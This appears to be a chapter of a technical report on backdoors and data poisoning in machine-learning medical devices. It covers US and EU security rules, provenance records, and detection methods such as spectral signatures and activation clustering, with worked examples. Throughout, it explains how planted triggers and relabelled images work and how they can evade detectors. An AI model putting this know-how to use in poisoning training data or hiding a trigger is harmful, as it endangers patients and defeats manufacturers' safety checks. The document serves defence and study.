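An audit would also miss the bias if the contractor had altered the test labels as well as the training labels. An audit that does find bias doesn't show whether anyone planted it, because a shortage of training data can produce the same result. To find out, the manufacturer would have to re-examine the group's training labels.

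### How likely an attack is

All of these experiments used research models, not marketed devices. Adverse event reports are of little use for estimating how often real attacks happen, because a miss caused by a backdoor looks like any other miss.

Ordinary faults probably matter more than backdoors. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which more than 80% of reported events with such devices involved problems in acquiring data. They consider feeding a device false data during use the easiest deliberate attack, and they judged 11 of 15 devices they examined to be susceptible to it. For language models that retrieve documents or act as agents, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as "often more pressing than data poisoning".

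Someone who can add a mark to X-rays in a hospital's archive can probably also alter or delete them, so they have little need to tamper with an encoder months in advance. This argument is weaker for the chatbot, since anyone can type a trigger phrase. Kulkarni and colleagues write of "tremendous incentives" to attack radiology models but don't identify anyone who has them.

By a rough estimate, ordinary errors would also cause far more missed diagnoses than a backdoor. Suppose 50 hospitals each use the X-ray product on 1,000 patients a month, and 10% of those patients have a collapsed lung. Through ordinary error, the device would miss about 6,000 of the 60,000 collapsed lungs a year. A backdoor that made the device report no collapsed lung for any patient at all 50 hospitals for a whole day would add about 150 misses. Even if such an attack happened every year, ordinary errors would cause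 about 40 times as many misses.

Averages understate the danger of a backdoor because an attacker can choose the victims and the moment. For example, 150 extra misses in a day would put more strain on hospitals than the same number spread over a year. Manufacturers can find and correct many ordinary faults through testing and monitoring, but a backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it.

Shared components make this worse. According to St John Lynch and colleagues, radiology devices typically start from widely available pretrained networks such as ResNet and VGG. If ten products of the same size used one tampered encoder, a day's attack could cause 1,500 extra misses, even if each manufacturer had tested its own product and found nothing. If a hospital bought a second product as a safeguard, both might fail on the same images. The experiment with Swedish signs suggests that an attacker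 would have less control over each product than this example assumes, but a partial failure across ten products could still be serious.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of such an attack, so under CEN's draft the manufacturer would judge the risk only by the severity of the harm, which could include death. But the X-ray product's risk file already lists death as a possible result of an ordinary miss, so severity alone doesn't make backdoors a higher priority than the 40% of collapsed lungs that the device misses on portable X-rays. The easiest precautions to justify are those that are cheap or also catch honest mistakes, such as confirming where the weights came from and having a second radiologist check a sample of the labels. An expensive search for backdoors is easier to justify for an encoder that many products share than for a small classifier that the manufacturer trained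 on its own data.

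## Security rules and provenance records for data and weights

Regulators ask manufacturers for some of the easier precautions against tampering, such as a list of the components in a device and proof that an update is genuine. But neither US device law nor the EU AI Act expressly requires anyone to scan a model for backdoors.

### Section 524B and the devices it reaches

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The section, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, covers "cyber devices". A cyber device contains software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Its manufacturer must:

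- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release
- maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and release patches, as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities
- give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including open-source and off-the-shelf ones

The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. Under its current premarket guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a device with a USB or serial port qualifies, even if the manufacturer never intended it to connect. The X-ray product is a cyber device because it fetches images from the hospital's archive over a network. A version that only read images from a USB stick would also be one.

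The statute doesn't mention training data, weights or backdoors. It does let the FDA add security requirements by regulation.

### What the FDA recommends

The premarket guidance applies to AI-enabled devices whether or not they have a network connection. The FDA recommends that manufacturers prepare a threat model, an analysis of how someone could attack the device, including through its supply chain. For the X-ray product, the threat model would include a tampered encoder. The manufacturer then assesses how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, because past incidents aren't a reliable guide to the probability of an attack. To use a backdoor in the encoder, an attacker would have to get the trigger onto a patient's X-ray, so the manufacturer would have to consider who can alter images in the hospital's archive.

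The guidance also explains that an error may be acceptable if it occurs occasionally in normal use, but an attacker could learn to cause it continuously. So if the X-ray product misses a collapsed lung on an image with an odd mark, the manufacturer should add the mark to other images and check whether it causes more misses, as a backdoor's trigger would.

The recommended security tests include feeding the software malformed inputs, scanning for known vulnerabilities, analyzing the program code, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include searching a model's weights for backdoors.

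The guidance is weakest on updates. For a new submission on a modified device, the FDA recommends less security documentation if the change is unlikely to affect cybersecurity. One of its examples is an algorithm change that does not alter the software's architecture, structure or connectivity. Replacing the encoder with a new version of the same design could fit that description, although new weights are an obvious way to introduce a backdoor. The manufacturer would do better to treat any new third-party weights as a security change.

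The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat. Under "model bias", it also warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training to trigger biased behaviour later. Its suggested controls for poisoning include authenticating and cleaning data, looking for anomalies, and using cryptographic hashes. But the minimum tests it names are penetration testing and fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails).

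Fuzz testing is poorly suited to finding backdoors. A backdoored X-ray model would respond to the trigger with an ordinary low score rather than a crash. Random input is also unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger were a 5-by-5 pattern of black and white pixels in a fixed place, random black and white pixels would produce an exact match about once in 34 million attempts, though a near match might sometimes be enough.

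### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 comes closer to requiring a search. The text published by the European Commission requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on training data or on "pre-trained components used in training". The X-ray encoder is such a component, and the requirement will apply to its manufacturer from 2 August 2028.

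The article doesn't specify a detection method or when detection is appropriate. A manufacturer could argue that controlled access to its data and a second reading of some labels are enough, while a notified body might want tests of the encoder itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

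### AAMI CR515 and FDA recognition

Manufacturers can find a more detailed list of threats in CR515, AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025). It covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, counts 15 types, including:

- poisoning of data or models, which can introduce backdoors
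- inputs designed to cause a wrong answer
- attacks that extract training data from a model
- changes to a model's output before it reaches the user
- compromised libraries or other third-party components

CR515 leaves out ordinary security threats. It supplements AAMI SW96, a standard on security risk management, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*. SW96 applies the ISO 14971 framework to security, so the X-ray manufacturer could organise its analysis with SW96 and take the machine learning threats from CR515. The FDA recommends separate but connected security and safety risk assessments. For example, the tampered encoder would appear in the security assessment, and the missed collapsed lung it could cause would appear in the safety assessment.

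CR515 is a consensus report, which AAMI can produce faster than a full standard. AAMI (2026) says its committee chose this format because the threats were developing quickly. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser at Brooke & Associates, told Arnett, the editor of the trade magazine 24x7, that CR515 doesn't make clear how its advice fits into existing controls on software design. Henry would build a security programme on a standard such as IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security across the software life cycle, and add points from CR515 where they apply.

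The FDA's recognition of CR515 took effect on 19 February 2026. As with ISO 14971, a manufacturer may now declare conformity to CR515 in its submission but doesn't have to. Even so, Henry has seen the FDA cite or copy text from recognised standards in letters about deficient submissions and in inspection findings. A declaration of conformity to CR515 would be weak evidence that a particular encoder is clean, because a manufacturer can consider a threat without testing the encoder for it.

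According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA has asked many more security questions about AI-enabled devices since it published the draft and recognised CR515. The questions cover data poisoning and control of data, and they have surprised makers of products that don't connect to the internet or have only a USB port. The firm gives no figures and sells advice on such submissions, but its account is consistent with the FDA's broad reading of section 524B. A manufacturer should therefore expect to be asked who could have changed its training data, even if the device works offline.

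### Keeping records for the X-ray product

To answer such questions, the manufacturer needs records of where its data came from. IEC PAS 63621, published as IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), is a voluntary specification for managing the data used to train and test medical models, and data suppliers can use it too. A manufacturer that follows it must keep data traceable, taking account of provenance, sample identity and dataset versions, or document why this isn't appropriate. The manufacturer must also consider whether the data could contribute to a hazardous situation.

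The specification defines data quality by the manufacturer's own requirements, so data can meet those requirements and still be poisoned. Each provenance control also has limits:

| Control | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Source record | What someone recorded about a file's origin | That the record is true |
| Access log for labels | Which account changed a label, and when | That the label is correct |
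| Matching hash | The file is the same as when someone hashed it | That it was clean at that moment |
| Valid signature | Someone with the signer's key signed this exact file | That the signer was honest or the file clean |
| Repeated training with an identical result | The recorded data and code produce these weights | That the data and code were clean |
| Bill of materials | What the manufacturer says the product contains | That the list is complete or the contents safe |

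The X-ray manufacturer would start with source records. For each training image, it would note the hospital, the date, the type of machine and who transferred the file. For the encoder, it would note the developer, version, web address and download date. These records make it easier to recover from an attack, though they don't prevent one. Suppose the manufacturer learns that one labelling contractor took bribes. If the records show that this contractor labelled 2,000 of the 40,000 training images, radiologists only have to recheck those.

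Each labeller should have a separate account, and the software should log every new or changed label in a file that labellers can't edit. If someone changed 50 labels from "collapsed lung" to "no finding" a month after the radiologists had finished, the log would show it. A sample of the labels still needs a second reading, because the log can't reveal labels that were false from the start.

The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of each file, the digital fingerprint that the manufacturer already uses to check its installed model. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. The FDA warns against using cyclic redundancy checks here, because they detect accidental damage but don't protect against a deliberate attacker.

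The manufacturer should hash the encoder as soon as it arrives and compare the result with the developer's published hash. If the published hash is on the same website as the file, an attacker who replaced one could probably replace the other, so a hash from an independent source is better evidence. A matching hash from either source does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the encoder when its developer published it.

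The manufacturer can also hash each training image together with its label. For 40,000 images, the hashes take only about 1.3 megabytes, and a later mismatch shows which pair changed. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because even saving an image in another format changes its hash.

A digital signature can show who produced a file, which a hash can't. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the encoder's developer signed the weights, the manufacturer could tell them from an impostor's, provided it had the right public key. The manufacturer should then sign its own complete release, and the device should load only files with a valid signature. The release should include the thresholds as well as the weights, because someone who raised the threshold far enough could make the device clear every patient without changing the model. The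 FDA also recommends signing version numbers, which helps prevent an attacker from passing off an older, less secure version as an update.

If an attacker tampers with a file before the manufacturer signs it, the signature will still be valid and won't reveal the change. A report by the research organisation MITRE warns that attacks on the automated systems companies use to build and release software could put malware into deployed products, according to 24x7. Such an attack could also alter a model before the manufacturer signs it.

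Reproducible training can reveal some of these alterations. An engineer who wasn't involved in the original training repeats it on a separate computer with the recorded images, code, settings and random numbers. This is practical for the X-ray product's small classifier. If the new weights are identical, the released classifier doesn't contain later edits or the effects of unrecorded images. An exact match may require the same type of processor and the same library versions. The FDA already recommends preserving the full build environment so that manufacturers can update devices safely. Accepting an approximate match is riskier because a small deliberate change could pass as rounding error. The manufacturer can't repeat the encoder's pretraining without the developer's data and code, and probably couldn't afford to even with them.

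Finally, the manufacturer should extend its bill of materials to models and datasets. Section 524B requires a list of software components, which arguably includes the encoder's weights but not the images used to train the classifier. A fuller list would identify, by hash, the encoder version, image set and training code version used to produce each classifier.

Listing encoders in the bill of materials would be most useful after someone discovered that one had been tampered with. The FDA recommends giving users the bill of materials in machine-readable form, so a hospital could search for the encoder across all its devices. Before buying a second X-ray product as a safeguard, the hospital could also check whether both products rely on the same encoder. A fine-tuned copy has a different hash from the original, so each entry should also name the original model.

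### When the provider won't disclose its training data

The manufacturer's own records for the encoder begin at the download. IEC PAS 63621 calls data without adequate records of their collection "data of unknown provenance" (DOUP), a counterpart to SOUP. Labelling the pretraining data as DOUP is honest but doesn't reduce the risk.

If the provider is a commercial supplier, the manufacturer can ask for more assurance without seeing the data. ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to have controls to ensure that suppliers meet its requirements. A contract could require the provider to state where its data came from, who could alter them and how it checked them for poisoning. An independent auditor could examine the data in confidence, or the provider could describe them to the FDA in a master file.

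The provider could also hash its dataset before training and give the manufacturer only the hash. In a later dispute, an auditor could use the hash to check that the provider was presenting the same dataset. The hash wouldn't prove that the provider had trained the model on that dataset, so the auditor would also need the training records.

The manufacturer can't get any of this from an organisation that posted an encoder online and won't answer questions. It can instead choose an encoder with published training data, if one performs well enough, or examine the weights it has. The chatbot's manufacturer has fewer options because it never receives the language model's weights, so it can't hash or inspect them. The provider could send a signed statement of the model version with each answer, but the manufacturer would have to trust the statement.

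The manufacturer can also limit the damage from a backdoor it hasn't found. The FDA recommends that manufacturers of connected devices explain how they would defend against or respond to an attack that could harm many patients at once. Across 50 hospitals with 1,000 patients a month each, the X-ray product flags about 300 patients a day, or 12 to 13 an hour if patients arrive evenly. At that rate, a clock hour with no flags would happen by chance only about once in 30 years, so the manufacturer could set an alarm for one. If an attacker made the device clear every patient, it would miss roughly 6 to 12 extra collapsed lungs before the alarm, compared with about 150 in a full day. Fewer patients arrive at night, so the alarm would need a longer window at night. It also wouldn't detect an attack on a single patient.

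## Detecting planted examples in training data

A manufacturer has to examine the images themselves to find any that someone planted before it hashed the dataset, because hashes and signatures can't reveal them. Suppose a labelling contractor takes 400 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, adds a small mark to each and labels them "clear". About 36,000 of the X-ray product's 40,000 training images are now labelled "clear", including these 400. A radiologist who rereads a random 1% of the images labelled "clear" would see about four of the planted ones, and could easily take their wrong labels for honest mistakes.

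The usual way to search the whole training set is to use the network trained on it. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, before classifying it. A network trained on the tampered data classifies a healthy chest as clear because it detects no sign of a collapsed lung, but classifies a planted image as clear because it detects the mark. The two images may therefore have different representations even though they receive the same classification.

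In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted altered pictures in a collection of handwritten digits, so that these made up a tenth of each class. Sorting the network's representations of the pictures into two groups separated planted from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on the raw pictures.

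### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for planted examples along the direction in which a class varies most. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data and collect the representations of every example with one label.
2. Subtract the mean of these representations from each of them.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most, which is the top singular vector *v* of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
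4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, ((*r* − mean) · *v*)², where *r* is its representation.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

Real representations have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. The example has ten images labelled "clear", of which eight are clean and two are planted. The mean of all ten representations is (0.8, 0.6). The direction of greatest variation runs from the clean group towards the planted pair. Written as a vector of length 1, it is also (0.8, 0.6), by coincidence.

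| Image | Representation | Projection after subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted (two images) | (4, 3) | 4.0 | 16.00 |
| Clean | (−1, −1) | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| Clean | (−1, 1) | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| Clean | (1, −1) | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clean | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | −0.2 | 0.04 |

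For a planted image, subtracting the mean leaves (3.2, 2.4), and the projection is 3.2 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 = 4. The user must guess an upper limit on the number of planted examples, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that number from each class. With a limit of two, it would remove three images here, the two planted ones and the clean one at (−1, −1).

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They planted 250 or 500 images in one class. In their main results, the method left at most 57 planted images in the training data, and often none. Images with the trigger then fooled the retrained network about as rarely as they fooled one trained on clean data.

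The method also discards many clean images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Overall accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%, but an average can't show whether the discarded images were mostly of one kind.

The method also needs a network whose learned features respond to the trigger, since Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak in the raw pixels. The X-ray product's encoder is never trained on the manufacturer's images, so the trigger may barely affect its output. The manufacturer would do better to use an inner layer of its own classifier, or to train a separate full network just for the search.

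### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method also works on one label at a time. It takes the representations from the network's last hidden layer, compresses each to about ten numbers, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. It would put the two planted images above in one cluster and the eight clean ones in the other.

But k-means always returns two clusters, even if nobody has tampered with the class. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the result:

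- **Size.** A planted cluster should be small. Clean classes in their tests split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score compares each point's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other. It is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and tampered ones 0.09 to 0.33.
- **Reclassification.** The user retrains the network without the suspect cluster and asks it to classify the removed examples. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while planted ones mostly get the label they had before the attacker changed it.

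The silhouette ranges overlap slightly even in these favourable tests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports much more overlap, with some clean sets scoring above sets that contained backdoor examples. Those backdoors were weaknesses that arose in normal training, so they may be harder to separate than planted ones. Chen and colleagues found reclassification the most reliable of the three tests, though it takes an extra round of training.

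They also suggest looking at what a suspect cluster contains. In a set of film reviews, the common words in a cluster of 479 "negative" reviews included "good", "funni" (a shortened form of "funny") and an odd signature the researchers had used as the trigger. For the X-ray product, the average of the images in a suspect cluster might show a bright spot where the mark is.

### Combining the two on X-rays

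Tamang combined both methods and tested them on 4,708 training images from PneumoniaMNIST, the collection of 28-by-28-pixel chest X-rays, and on 50,000 from CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square, 3 pixels wide, near the bottom right corner. On the X-rays, the attack relabelled images of pneumonia as normal, much like the contractor's attack on the X-ray product. Planted images made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set, and Tamang trained five networks at each rate on each dataset.

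The fused score is

fused score = ½ × spectral rank + ½ × clustering flag

The spectral rank is an image's position among the spectral scores of its class, from 0 to 1. The flag is 1 if the image is in the smaller cluster and that cluster makes up no more than 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. AUC in this table is the chance that a planted image scores higher than a clean one.

| Dataset | Planted | Spectral AUC | Planted images flagged by clustering | Fused AUC |
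|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On X-rays with nothing planted, clustering wrongly flagged no images in any of the five runs. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it flagged none in three runs but 1,731 (3.5%) and 1,499 (3.0%) in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for the difference, and a manufacturer who ran the search only once could get either result.

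The improvement over spectral signatures on the X-rays is less impressive than it looks. Every class, including the untampered one, has its own top-ranked images, so even a perfect ordering within the tampered class can't reach an AUC of 1. Based on the published counts, a perfect ordering would give AUCs of about 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates, almost exactly what Tamang measured. So the spectral scores probably put nearly every planted X-ray at the top of its class, and the clustering flag mainly showed which class to look in. Tamang doesn't claim that the fused score beats clustering alone.

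Tamang also tried a rule that counted an image as planted only if clustering flagged it and its spectral score was in the top 10% of its class. In the one run with published details, this rule caught 145 of 235 planted images, while clustering alone caught all 235 with no false positives. The combined rule could not have caught many more, because a tenth of that class is only 145 images.

The failure on CIFAR-10 is more serious, since the attack worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. Planting 10% of the whole dataset in one class meant adding 5,000 images to the 5,000 already there, so neither cluster was likely to fall below the 35% limit, and clustering flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why the spectral scores failed, but the formula suggests a reason. When half of a class is planted, the mean lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it and get similar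 squared scores. An attacker would need thousands of images to do this to the X-ray product's "clear" class, but only 60 for a rare disease with 60 training images.

### Sorting with a second model

A model trained elsewhere can check whether labels fit their images. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions. For each training image, they calculated −log *p*, where *p* is the probability CLIP assigns to the image's label. A high value suggests that the label doesn't match the image, as when an image of a collapsed lung is labelled clear.

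This wouldn't expose a planted image with a correct label, so the method also calculates the same quantity for the suspect network early in its training. A trigger makes an image unusually easy to learn, which gives a very low value. The method treats an image as suspicious if it is among the 10% that fit worst according to CLIP or the 10% with the lowest values from the suspect network. It then retrains the network on images that look clean by both measures and makes it unlearn the suspicious ones. Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

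Because these limits are percentages, the method treats 10% to 20% of the images as suspicious even when none are planted. For the X-ray product, that would be 4,000 to 8,000 images.

The method also depends on how accurate the second model is on the subject. Xu and colleagues tried three attacks on 17 datasets, none of them medical. One attack still succeeded every time on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP named the right digit only 13.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. A general model may be just as poor at recognising collapsed lungs. The manufacturer could use a medical model such as CheXzero instead. But when CheXzero misses a collapsed lung, the correct label looks wrong, so the filter would discard more correctly labelled images from the groups in which CheXzero misses collapsed lungs most often.

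If the second model is itself backdoored, it may accept the images it should flag. Xu and colleagues tested a backdoored CLIP in three situations, including one where CLIP and the training data had the same trigger and target class. The attack success rate stayed below 1% each time. But they used only one simple, fixed trigger, and they explain that either model could detect it, so the suspect network could reveal it without CLIP. The house-number result, where the suspect network's own signal wasn't enough, suggests that this wouldn't work for every trigger. A manufacturer should therefore choose a second model from a different developer, trained on different data, and shouldn't use the X-ray product's own encoder to check the images.

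### When the planted images don't stand out

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, and the network became more likely to classify anything with a hat as a cat. Nothing in the data distinguishes this from a collection in which cats happen to wear hats. A chest drain or a hospital's lettering on an X-ray could likewise be an accidental shortcut or a backdoor trigger.

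Spectral signatures assume that the planted group is large enough and far enough away to determine the main direction of variation. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups well if

(distance between the group means)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction and ε is the planted share of the class. In the ten-image example, σ² is 0.75 and ε is 0.2, so the squared distance has to be at least 22.5, and it is 25. With 400 planted images among about 36,000, the means would have to be about 23σ apart, and with 40 they would have to be about 74σ apart. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but a small planted group generally has to be much more distinctive than a large one.

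Clustering has the same weakness, and both methods work less well when the clean and planted representations overlap. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), this happens with subtle triggers such as a single altered pixel. Khaddaj and colleagues write that an attacker who knows about these defences can design planted examples to overlap with clean ones.

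Medical datasets also tend to be unbalanced, with many more healthy patients than ill ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, took images from small classes, relabelled them as the largest class and varied the ratio between class sizes. An attacker who relabels X-rays of collapsed lungs as clear does the same. The table gives the share of planted CIFAR-10 images that each method found at two ratios. The X-ray product's ratio, about 9 to 1, lies between them. The SIG and Narcissus attacks leave the labels correct.

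| Attack | Class ratio | Spectral signatures | Clustering | Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, wrong label | 2:1 | 55.6% | 56.1% | 96.7% |
| Fixed pattern, wrong label | 100:1 | 29.7% | 39.2% | 100% |
| SIG | 2:1 | 62.1% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| SIG | 100:1 | 10.0% | 0% | 73.9% |
| Narcissus | 2:1 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 95.6% |
| Narcissus | 100:1 | 0% | 0% | 67.4% |

Both older methods did much worse here than in their inventors' tests, even at a ratio of 2 to 1. They can sometimes detect planted examples that are correctly labelled, but they found almost none of those planted using the Narcissus attack. Because those examples are correctly labelled, a radiologist who rechecked the labels would find no errors.

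Lin and colleagues' own method adds random noise to each image and measures how much the network's answer changes. A trigger tends to hold the answer steady, so the method flags images whose answers hardly change, using about 100 trusted clean images to set the cutoff. Because it judges each image separately, imbalance affects it less. In theory, its false alarm rate should be at most about 6% at the settings used, but it ranged from 3% to 19% in the six cases in the table. At a false alarm rate of 10%, radiologists would have to reread about 4,000 clean X-rays to find the 400 planted ones.

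### Rare patients look like planted ones

If the two distant points in the ten-image example were patients with a rare disease, the numbers in the table would be the same, and the algorithm would remove both patients. In the NIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), reviewers asked for tests on natural subgroups within a class, and one objected that Tran and colleagues hadn't checked whether harmless outliers would fool the method. The published paper includes a test that merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, and the method still found nearly all the planted images. But two large groups of animals are an easier test than a few unusual patients.

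In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how filtering can harm underrepresented groups. They used EPIc, a filter that repeatedly removes examples that look isolated during training. One task was to identify blond people in photographs of celebrities, few of which showed blond men. EPIc removed blond men at about the same rate as planted images. The lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped the filter from removing blond men. Overall accuracy was 94% either way. The study used no medical images, but a filter that removes whatever looks isolated can't distinguish a real patient's unusual chest image from a planted one.

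Some methods for reducing bias can also strengthen a backdoor. They give extra weight to the examples that a network gets wrong, on the assumption that these come from neglected groups. In the same task, one such method selected 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the planted images. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the planted images from getting extra weight. Adding a filter didn't solve the problem, because a strict filter left too few blond men and a lenient one left too many planted images.

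A manufacturer that knows which X-rays came from portable machines can give those images more weight directly, instead of using an algorithm to infer which images to weight. Any planted image recorded as portable would still get more weight, so the manufacturer should check the labels in that group before weighting it.

### Checking what a filter removes

The manufacturer should treat the filter's output as a list of images to examine, and keep them all. Suppose the X-ray product's training set has 4,000 images labelled as collapsed lungs, 320 of them from patients under 25, and spectral signatures would remove 300 images from each class. That is 600 images out of 40,000, or 1.5%, which sounds harmless. Among the collapsed lungs, the removals might look like this:

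| Patients with a collapsed lung | Training images | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 320 | 150 | 47% |
| 25 and over | 3,680 | 150 | 4% |
| All | 4,000 | 300 | 7.5% |

The manufacturer has to calculate the share of training examples removed for each subgroup within each label. It should group examples by hospital, type of machine and labeller, as well as by age and sex. For a rare disease with only a dozen training images, it should check every image removed.

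If the filter flags a high share of images from one group, it may have mistaken images of unusual patients for planted ones. But a real attack could produce the same result, since Kulkarni and colleagues' attack altered the labels of one chosen group. Radiologists should reread the flagged images mixed with unflagged ones from the same group, without knowing which are which. If the labels are right and the flagged images share no source or odd mark, the images should go back into the training set.

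Correcting a wrong label may be better than deleting the image. Chen and colleagues gave planted digits their true labels and continued training, which reduced the test error on clean and tampered images combined from more than 31% to less than 2% in every class. Relabelling keeps the patient in the dataset and trains the network to ignore the planted mark.

The final check is to train one model with the disputed images and one without, then compare their sensitivity in each subgroup on trusted test images. If removing the disputed images lowers sensitivity in young patients from 90% to 75%, the filter has created a bias, whatever the overall sensitivity. If the test set includes few young patients, the comparison could easily miss a fall of that size, so the rereading matters more for small groups.

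*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes searching for abnormal examples within each subgroup of each class, then testing the retrained model on clean data. A filter that works this way would compare young patients with other young patients. The method needs reliable subgroup records, and a dozen images are too few to define what is normal for a group.

### Software a manufacturer can install

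| Tool | Methods | Data it accepts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Images, tables and other types | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| aegis-scan | Both, plus Tamang's fused score | Images only | Described in September 2026 |
| CGD | Xu and colleagues' CLIP-guided method | Images | Research code published with the 2025 paper |

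ART is the most established of the three. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 1.9 million downloads and a permissive MIT licence. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* describes the range of data types supported by the toolbox as a whole, so a manufacturer with heart traces or patient records would have to check that the detection functions work on that data.

ART also has a security flaw in its component for the Kubeflow workflow system. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, versions up to 1.20.1 load model files unsafely there, so a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity and still listed it as new in July 2026. Screening a dataset shouldn't need that component, but the manufacturer should run ART on an isolated computer, especially if ART also loads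 third-party models.

Tamang released aegis-scan under the open Apache 2.0 licence and tested it only on tiny images. Even with these, the spectral calculation ran out of memory until Tamang changed the software behind it. The same network applied to X-rays 224 pixels wide would produce about 400,000 numbers per image, so the 36,000 clear images would take up roughly 58 gigabytes before the analysis began. A manufacturer would have to adapt the tool and then test it by planting marked images in a copy of its own data. That test is worth doing with any of the three tools, because it shows how many planted images of a given kind the tool finds in the manufacturer's data.

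The chest pain chatbot is harder to screen. Spectral signatures and clustering both work within one label at a time, such as "emergency" or "not an emergency" for a set of messages. Free-text conversations don't have labels, so the manufacturer would first have to sort the answers into categories.

### When the pretraining data are unavailable

All these methods require access to the training examples, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) notes is true of data screening in general. The X-ray manufacturer can screen its own 40,000 images but not the images the developer used to train the encoder. It therefore can't find or count planted images in the developer's data, or retrain the encoder without them.

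Finding no planted examples in the manufacturer's own 40,000 images is almost no evidence that the encoder is free of backdoors. If someone planted a backdoor during pretraining, its trigger may not appear on any of those images, so a search of them would find nothing unusual.

Even if the developer published its images, searching them for planted examples would be difficult. Many encoders learn without labels, so there would be no classes to search within, and the published copy might differ from the one used for training. A commercial developer that screens its own data could also report how many images it removed from each patient group. If the developer won't screen the data, the manufacturer can use only methods that need just the model.

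## Detecting and removing backdoors in trained models

A manufacturer that can't screen the pretraining data can still examine the finished model. The X-ray manufacturer has a file with all of the encoder's weights, so it can inspect the encoder's internals. The chatbot's manufacturer can only exchange messages with a language model on the provider's computers, so it can't use most of the methods that researchers have developed.

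| What the manufacturer has | What it can try |
|---|---|
| Full weights | Rebuilding triggers, comparing the weights with those of other models, reading internal activations, pruning and retraining |
| Outputs with probabilities | Searching for replies that the model favours suspiciously strongly |
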